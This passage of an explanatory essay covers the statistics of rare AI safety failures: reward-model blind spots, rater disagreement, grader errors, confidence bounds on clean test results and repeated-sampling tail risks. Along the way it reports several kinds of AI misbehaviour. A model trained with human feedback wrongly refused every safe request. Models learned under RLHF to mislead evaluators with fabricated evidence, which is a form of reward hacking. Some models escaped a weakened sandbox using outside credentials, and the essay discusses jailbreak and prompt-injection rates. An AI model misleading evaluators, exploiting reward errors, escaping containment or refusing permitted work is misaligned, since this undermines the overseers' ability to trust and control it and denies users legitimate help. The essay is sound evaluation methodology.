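The table combines this with the odds formula, assuming a 5% starting failure rate and an ideal run with β = 0.5.

| Raters preferring the safe output | Learned gap | Failure rate after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 | 10.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 4.6 | about 5 in 1,000,000 |

This example is simplified because it assumes the same level of rater agreement for every failure. Suppose instead that raters prefer the safe output 99.5% of the time on most comparisons, but only half the time on the 1% that involve some obscure harm. Their average is still 99%, but the reward model learns to score safe and harmful outputs equally when that harm is involved.

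The gap also measures how reliably raters reject an output, not how bad the output is. A rude answer that 99% of raters reject gets a gap of 4.6. A dangerous answer that only 73% recognize as dangerous gets a gap of 1.0, so training suppresses the rude answer far more strongly.

### Rare failures leave few labels

This assumes that raters compared enough examples for the reward model to learn $a$. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, or between 132,000 and 297,000 outputs in total. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear among them one to three times on average. Each appearance would add three to eight comparisons, out of a total of at least 198,000. The reward model's score for such a failure therefore depends almost entirely on generalization from other outputs.

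In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data. They then had it score three kinds of answer to requests that a language model should refuse: a perfect refusal, a badly worded refusal, and an answer containing the disallowed content. It scored all three roughly the same, even though the failures were ordinary and blatant.

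Human safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's enlarged training data, but the first language model the researchers trained with them refused every safe request in the test set. The raters had compared too few refusals of safe requests, so the reward model scored refusing almost as high as helping. The researchers had to add refusals by hand as low-ranked examples and train again.

The 1% of the data changed the model's behaviour on every request, so the training generalized widely, but in the wrong direction, because of an imbalance that nobody had noticed. The researchers found the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and they found it because a model that refuses everything is easy to notice. A similar gap in coverage that affected one output in 100,000 would produce no such obvious sign.

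### When raters disagree

Even experts often disagree about harm, as the 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians showed. Agreement between two raters differs from $a$. If each clinician independently reached the better judgement with the same probability on every case, that probability would be 82% to 87%, and the gap would be about 1.5 to 1.9. Real cases vary in difficulty, so some would have a much wider gap and others almost none.

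This kind of disagreement narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Developers can reduce the disagreement by writing clearer instructions, or by asking several raters and using the majority's choice. Mu and colleagues used annotators with months of practice on similar prompts, and found that such work needs weekly audits to catch gaps in the instructions.

Adding raters does not help if they all make the same mistake. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. A majority of American raters might well have preferred the same answers.

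### When raters cannot see the harm

Even careful raters miss some harms. A program can contain a security flaw that takes an hour to find, and a false medical claim can come with a plausible citation. If the flawed output looks as good as the sound one, raters choose between them at random, and their choices don't train the model to avoid the flaw. If the flawed output looks better, raters favor it and training makes the flaw more common.

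*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human-feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general human preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs in much the same way.

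They then hired 35 people for the reading task, who had three minutes per answer, and ten students for the programming task, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

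| Setting | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

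Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems with the training setup. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly, and the reward can only favour persuasive arguments.

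The three researchers first reproduced the original pattern in one setting, the reading task with the general reward. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, since people short of time cannot check long documents either.

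The critics are right that the original result does not show how ordinary human-feedback training affects answers to ordinary questions. The human measurements are still relevant, because people accepted more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that couldn't check them. Even in a well-built pipeline, the reward model likewise can't check for harms that raters cannot see. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to hidden harms than to typical ones. However, neither study measured rare failures, and the size of the effect in a sound pipeline is unknown.

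### When the reward model misreads unusual text

Benchmarks for reward models check whether a model scores a good answer above a bad one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a widely used example. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets, one of them on safety. Except in the subset for ties, each case has one good response and three rejected ones, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

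*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested how well reward models perform when the test cases are perturbed. Nearly all the models had a high risk of failing on safety comparisons, and the weaknesses were much more evident on RewardBench 2 than on an older benchmark. Reward models that are fragile under small changes may misjudge rare failures, because many of these are unusual versions of familiar ones.

Even high benchmark accuracy would be only modest reassurance. The original *RewardBench* (2024) counts a reward model as correct whenever it scores the good answer higher, however small the gap, but suppression depends on the size of that gap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores went with worse results after training. The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2*, concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not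 sufficient.

#### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the KL penalty can completely fail to protect against the reward model's errors. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the starting model produces outputs with an extreme error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

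Suppose first that the true value is light-tailed but the errors make the reward heavy-tailed. Then, for any average reward and any KL limit, however small, some model reaches that reward within that limit while being no more useful than the starting model. The proof works by shifting a small amount of probability onto outputs with enormous scores. For example, if the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, moving 1% of outputs above a score of 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL term of about 0.15. Moving 0.001% of outputs above 1,000,000 also raises it by at least 10, with a KL term of 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which is a light tail, each of these moves would have a KL term of about 10.

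In the case that involves the smallest change to the model, it behaves as it did before training in 99,999 answers out of 100,000 and exploits the reward model's error in the other one. An ordinary test would probably miss that answer. The theorem requires only that none of the answer's high score come from real quality, so the answer need not be harmful. The theorem also does not show that training will produce such a model, which the researchers say depends on how the training proceeds.

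The second result is reassuring, but it assumes that the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true value has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters, to see which case applies. The larger model's scores on 16,000 outputs from a chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random word fragments were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. A chat model that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL term above 13. The theorem, by contrast, describes large reward gains with little KL divergence.

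This evidence counts against the catastrophic case for those two models. But a sample of 16,000 outputs contains little information about errors that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Independence is the weaker assumption, and the researchers think it fails in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which optimizing harder against small reward models eventually made the outputs worse. They also give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet selecting for ever higher reward brings no lasting gain in value because the largest errors occur on mediocre outputs.

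Limiting rewards to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case. But it also limits how heavily the reward model can penalize a disaster.

Many developers also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the new model's outputs, which should correct reward-model errors that the new model has learned to exploit. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can instead reinforce those errors. In their simulations, this happens mostly when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Their language-model tests compared overall answer quality on 817 questions, so they don't measure how retraining affects rare failures.

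### Written rules and model graders

Some developers no longer depend on raters for each judgement. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has used written rules and a model grader in its safety training since GPT-4. Other developers have asked a model which of two answers is less harmful according to general principles, which are much less specific than OpenAI's rules.

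Mu and colleagues break the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A fixed language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and the developer adds it to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

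Here $\phi_i$ is usually the grader's probability for one statement, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. The researchers chose the weights by generating good and bad answers to about 6,700 prompts and requiring the better answer in each pair to score at least one point higher. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

The comparison covers three large models: one trained for helpfulness alone, one with added human safety ratings, and one with added rules. The last column uses real users' unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

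| Training | Unsafe outputs (human evaluation) | Safe requests refused (human evaluation) | Unsafe outputs (WildChat, rule grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The model trained with rules scored 97.1, against 91.7 for the model trained on human ratings, on the researchers' main measure, an F1 score that combines safety with willingness to answer safe requests. That balance may be right for a chatbot, but the model trained on human ratings produced fewer unsafe answers in both tests, which matters to a reviewer worried about rare severe outputs. Rules are not inherently laxer, though. When the researchers set the weights high by hand in a further experiment, the rules matched the human ratings on safety with fewer needless refusals.

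The WildChat figures also depend on the grader. Compared with helpfulness training alone, the rules cut unsafe outputs by 87% as measured by the rule grader, 84% by OpenAI's moderation model, and 66% by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

Written rules help most with disagreement among raters, because a single grader applies the same policy to every answer. Changing the policy also doesn't require a new round of labelling. Rules help with coverage too, because the grader can penalize a bad answer the first time training samples it, even if no rater has compared one like it. However, the grader cannot penalize answers that training never samples.

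Rules help much less with harms that are hard to spot. The method suits behaviour that can be divided into what Mu and colleagues call "explicit, easy-to-judge propositions", and a subtle flaw in a long program is hard to judge. A stronger grader might catch flaws that a hurried rater would miss, but these experiments did not test that.

The grader can also misread answers, because it is itself a language model. Its average accuracy on the labelled answers rose from 44% for the smallest version to 94% for the largest, but the researchers had used those same answers to tune its instructions. If its mistakes are scattered, training can average them out. If it consistently misreads one unusual kind of harmful answer, training will never penalise that kind, and an automated test that uses the same grader will miss it as well. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared errors, which is why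 they added outside classifiers and human evaluators to their tests.

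## How much does a low or zero failure count prove?

A test that finds no failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and anyone who knows how many prompts the test used can work out the limit. Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes, and that every output has the same probability $p$ of being a failure, independently of the others. An output is then acceptable with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ outputs in the test are acceptable with probability

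$$(1-p)^n$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to public safety tests. StrongREJECT, for example, has 313 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 73.1% chance of passing all of them, so passing does little to rule out such a model.

### The rule of three

To turn a clean result into an upper confidence bound, find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

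$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting zero counts in medicine. If a model has zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

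The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, which would depend on what else we know about the model. The true rate may be far below 0.57%.

A test that finds a few failures also gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. The exact bound, from the Clopper-Pearson interval, is the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of finding that many failures or fewer.

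| Failures found | Upper bound, roughly | In 520 prompts | In 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.57% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.91% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2.0% | 0.11% |

A model has to fail much less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a failure. A model that fails 0.05% of the time would pass that test only 22% of the time, and even one that fails 0.01% of the time would pass only 74% of the time.

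Even a small bound can allow many failures. If a developer randomly sampled 520 of ChatGPT's estimated nine million weekly messages with signs of suicidal thinking and found no bad responses, the bound would allow about 52,000 bad responses a week.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A safety reviewer often wants to compare two specific possibilities, such as whether training halved a failure rate or left it alone. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio for this. It divides the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower one:

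$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^n$$

A model tested on 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no failures if its failure rate is 0.1%, and a 77% chance if the rate is 0.05%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the result is no evidence either way. After seeing no failures, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%.

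With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives a ratio of 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. This is strong evidence, and Kaur uses it to argue against critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. I think that is fair for common failures.

The table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds between a failure rate and half that rate.

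| Higher rate | Odds shift by 2 | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A reviewer should demand a larger shift when releasing an unsafe model would do much more harm than delaying a safe one. If it would do 100 times as much harm, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's decision rule requires a 100-fold shift.

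Kaur also concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify sufficiently rare failures. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a benchmark cannot detect even a twofold shift in failure rates below about 0.0014%. That limit is an assumption, and a developer who can run a million prompts could detect the same shift at rates ten times lower. The result also applies only to independent draws at a fixed rate, and some methods avoid brute-force sampling.

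The paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur says its mathematics is elementary and decades old, so the formulas are easy to check, but the assumptions about real tests need more scrutiny.

#### When one failure tells us more than none

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. For 520 prompts and a suspected halving of the failure rate, the two are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is 0.133%. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, a smaller shift. As failures become rarer, these multipliers approach 2 and 1, respectively.

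When the higher rate is between 0.133% and about 0.27%, the clean result favours the lower rate and the single failure in 520 prompts favours the higher one, but the clean result is stronger evidence. Above about 0.27%, the single failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually produce more than one failure. At 1%, for instance, the test should find about five.

A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can fail that way, however many other tests it passes, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about conventional software. Testing might reveal that an aircraft's terrain warning sounds too late at a certain combination of altitude and descent rate. That proves the fault exists, but a regulator still needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions.

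### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur audited eight widely used test suites through calculations based on their sizes, without running any models. The suites range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, and she assumed the same failure rates for all of them.

If the true failure rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a test needs 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has.

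Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites' power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. AdvBench's is 22.6%, so a developer who had halved the rate from 1% would usually fail to show it with that suite. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement.

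The suites don't all measure harmful output. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit is therefore best used to judge how much a test of 250 or 2,100 prompts can show.

#### Searching harder instead of testing more

The calculations so far concern a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends them to red-teaming campaigns, in which testers adapt their attacks to the model's answers. How much a campaign's result proves depends on how much more often the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one.

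In one of her invented examples, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To lower the odds as much, a fixed test distinguishing a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs from a 0.05% rate would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output. But if the campaign also succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

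A developer can estimate the first of these success rates by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, a reader can't tell whether the red team failed because the model was safe or because the attacks were poor.

### When test outputs are not independent

All these formulas treat each prompt as an independent sample. Real tests often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others too, so 520 prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent ones.

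A standard correction divides the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153, and the rule of three would give a bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. (The family size and correlation are illustrative, not measurements of AdvBench.) Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly for a reported bound.

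Repeated sampling raises a similar problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from the AI company Anthropic, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The model card therefore lacks the rate per response, which is the most relevant one to users because they receive individual responses.

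### The cost of confirming an 82% reduction

A developer who claims a percentage reduction has to measure two failure rates, and chance affects both. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per model is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power. The table applies the formula to the same 82% reduction at different starting rates.

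| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | about 260 |
| 1% | 0.18% | about 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.018% | about 13,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.0018% | about 138,000 |

In every row, the developer should expect about 13 or 14 failures from the old model and two or three from the new one. As failures become rarer, the developer has to generate more acceptable outputs to collect those few failures. Because these counts are small, the approximation slightly underestimates the number of prompts an exact test would need.

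These numbers show only that the rate fell, not by how much, since two or three failures could easily have been one or five.

A test of 260 prompts is enough to confirm an 82% reduction in common failures. But a severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would have only about a 2.6% chance of appearing in that test, even before training.

### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read every output in a test as large as 138,000 outputs, so a language model usually grades them. The grader's errors matter far more when failures are rare.

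Take a true failure rate of 0.01% and a grader with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of real failures. Give it a false-positive rate of 1%, so that it wrongly flags one acceptable output in 100. Among a million outputs, the numbers are:

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable outputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

About 99% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. The measured failure rate is 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate, and a model that never failed would still score 1.00%.

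If training then cuts the real failures by 82%, from 100 to 18, total flags fall from 10,089 to about 10,016, so the developer sees a reduction of only 0.7%. Detecting that change would take about 29 million prompts per model, compared with 138,000 with a perfect grader. Even then, if the grader wrongly flagged one model's acceptable outputs slightly more often than the other's, that difference could outweigh the real change.

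Missed failures can also make the failure rate appear to fall when it hasn't. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading settings, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. A count of only the caught errors would have fallen by 41%, even though the model answered the same questions wrongly both times.

#### Correcting the count

If the grader's error rates are known, a developer can work backwards from the flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of outputs that the grader flags is then

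$$\text{flagged}=s\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{\text{flagged}-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this is (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89, which correctly returns 0.01%.

The developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows the interval.

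The correction is sensitive to small errors here because its numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the developer estimates the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.12%, twelve times too high. An estimate of 1.1% would make it negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader barely distinguishes failures from acceptable outputs. The denominator here is 0.89, which is large enough to avoid that problem.

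Errors of that size are ordinary. With 10,000 human-labelled acceptable outputs, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the failure rate the developer is trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to half the failure rate would take about four million labels. People could estimate the failure rate just as precisely by grading about 40,000 outputs themselves, so the automated grader saves no human work in this case.

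Newer estimators have the same problem. One method discussed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the grader's results to refine it. But 10,000 labelled outputs would contain only one real failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes putting bounds on the grader's error rates. Here, those bounds would help only if they fixed the false-positive rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

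A more practical approach is to have people check every flagged output. In the example, they would read about 10,000 outputs instead of a million and find 90 real failures. This removes the false alarms if the reviewers are accurate, but the ten missed failures remain among the nearly 990,000 outputs that nobody has read. The developer can test the grader on known failures to estimate how many it misses, but unknown failures may be harder to detect.

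### What recent system cards report

Recent system cards vary a lot in how much of this a reader can check. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result with an exact failure count and exact sample size. None of the documents reported how strongly the test outputs depended on one another.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that break its usage policy. The failure rate is therefore 1.24%, with a range of 0.95% to 1.53%. If the margin is a 95% interval and the responses were independent, the test included about 5,600 responses. That is enough to measure the overall rate well, but a type of failure that never appeared in the test could still have a rate of up to 0.05%.

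The margin of error also limits comparisons between models. If two models were tested this way, the difference between their failure rates would have a margin of about 0.4 points, a third of Opus 4.1's failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its election integrity results as slightly below Claude Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". That wording is correct if chance could explain the difference, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

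A small difference in success rates can also mean a large relative difference in failure rates. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview's failure rate is therefore about 2.2%, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a 94% reduction. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks in its description of the test. About 240 independent attacks per model would be enough to detect a fall that large, so the improvement is probably real. The remaining failure rate is much less certain. One failure in 476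 attacks and 21 in 10,000 both round to 0.21%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.2% in the first case and 0.32% in the second.

The same problem affects the card's 99.99% score on tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. One failure in 10,000 tests would put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 0.06%, while ten in 100,000 would put it at 0.02%. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

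OpenAI does report 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The intervals account for chance but not for the selection problem described earlier, since attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI made the test of its newest model fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

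OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but OpenAI's safety overview doesn't give the counts. A test of that size can reliably confirm a halving only if the older model received about 47 flags or more, a rate of roughly 0.09%. The flags were also automated, so the true reduction depends on how many were false alarms.

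Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The results also don't necessarily hold for later models. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since reported regressions in jailbreak resistance in those two models and adjusted both in response.

For comparison, a test of Anthropic's newest models has a known sample size. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus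 5.5.

Assuming exactly 1,800 independent scenarios, the relative reduction from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 89%, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios, and confirming a difference that small would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. A more dangerous kind of escape that never occurred in the 1,800 scenarios could still happen in up to 0.17% of such scenarios.

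## How often does a trained model still fail when the same prompt is repeated?

Most of the tests in the last section put each prompt to the model once. One acceptable answer is weak evidence that the thousandth will be acceptable, because the model samples its words anew each time. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that one output to a given prompt is a failure. If it is 0.01%, one attempt will almost certainly pass, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Attempts add up even when nobody is attacking the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also sample again whenever they retry.

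### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

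| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the two percentages correspond to one request and 56 requests.

Both columns count requests, not outputs. A request counts toward the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so a model could reach 74.0% even if only 0.0074% of its outputs were harmful. The result shows that most requests can produce a harmful answer, but such answers could still be very rare.

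The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave them to more. A short test would therefore favour Llama-3.1-8B, even though it fails on more requests in heavy use. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't necessarily produce more harmful outputs in total, since Qwen2.5-7B might fail more often on each request where it does fail.

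#### Could the grader have caused this?

The grader was a small language model that StrongREJECT's creators fine-tuned for the task. It gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 and above as harmful. Only the top score requires a full and correct answer. One example that scored 0.75 warned that forging identity documents is illegal and then offered "general steps". Some of the counted failures are therefore fairly mild.

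False alarms are a bigger concern. If each request were repeated 10,000 times, a grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as failing, even for a model that never failed. Very few graders have been accurate enough to rule this out.

The differences between models limit how much false alarms can explain. If all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% came from false alarms, the grader's false-positive rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, but its actual figure is 74%. Unless Llama's acceptable answers are much harder to grade, most of that 74% must be real failures by the grader's standard. Olmo's figure is less certain, and people would need to read the flagged outputs to confirm it.

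### Temperature, truncation and random seeds

Angell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which means that each token came up with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. At another temperature $T$, the probabilities change to

$$p_T(w)\;\propto\;p(w)^{1/T}$$

where $w$ is a possible next token. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already probable, and greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches zero.

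Lowering the sampling temperature makes unlikely failures rarer and likely ones more frequent. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and at a temperature of 1 it has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful answer. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance falls to about one in a million, and greedy decoding eliminates it. If the chance were 51% instead, greedy decoding would start a harmful answer every time.

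Many services also truncate the distribution, for instance by allowing only the ten most probable tokens at each step. This makes some outputs impossible, so a failure rate measured without truncation can be too high for a service that truncates. Some rare failures remain, though. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a low-probability token that was consistently among the ten most probable, and the model gave harmful answers after producing it. Anyone who runs an open model can also choose their own sampling settings.

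To measure how much sampling settings matter, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random sampling). Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

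When prompts were repeated at the same temperature, the average share whose label changed rose from 7.8% with greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help anyone. More random sampling can therefore reveal more prompts that sometimes fail without raising the overall failure rate.

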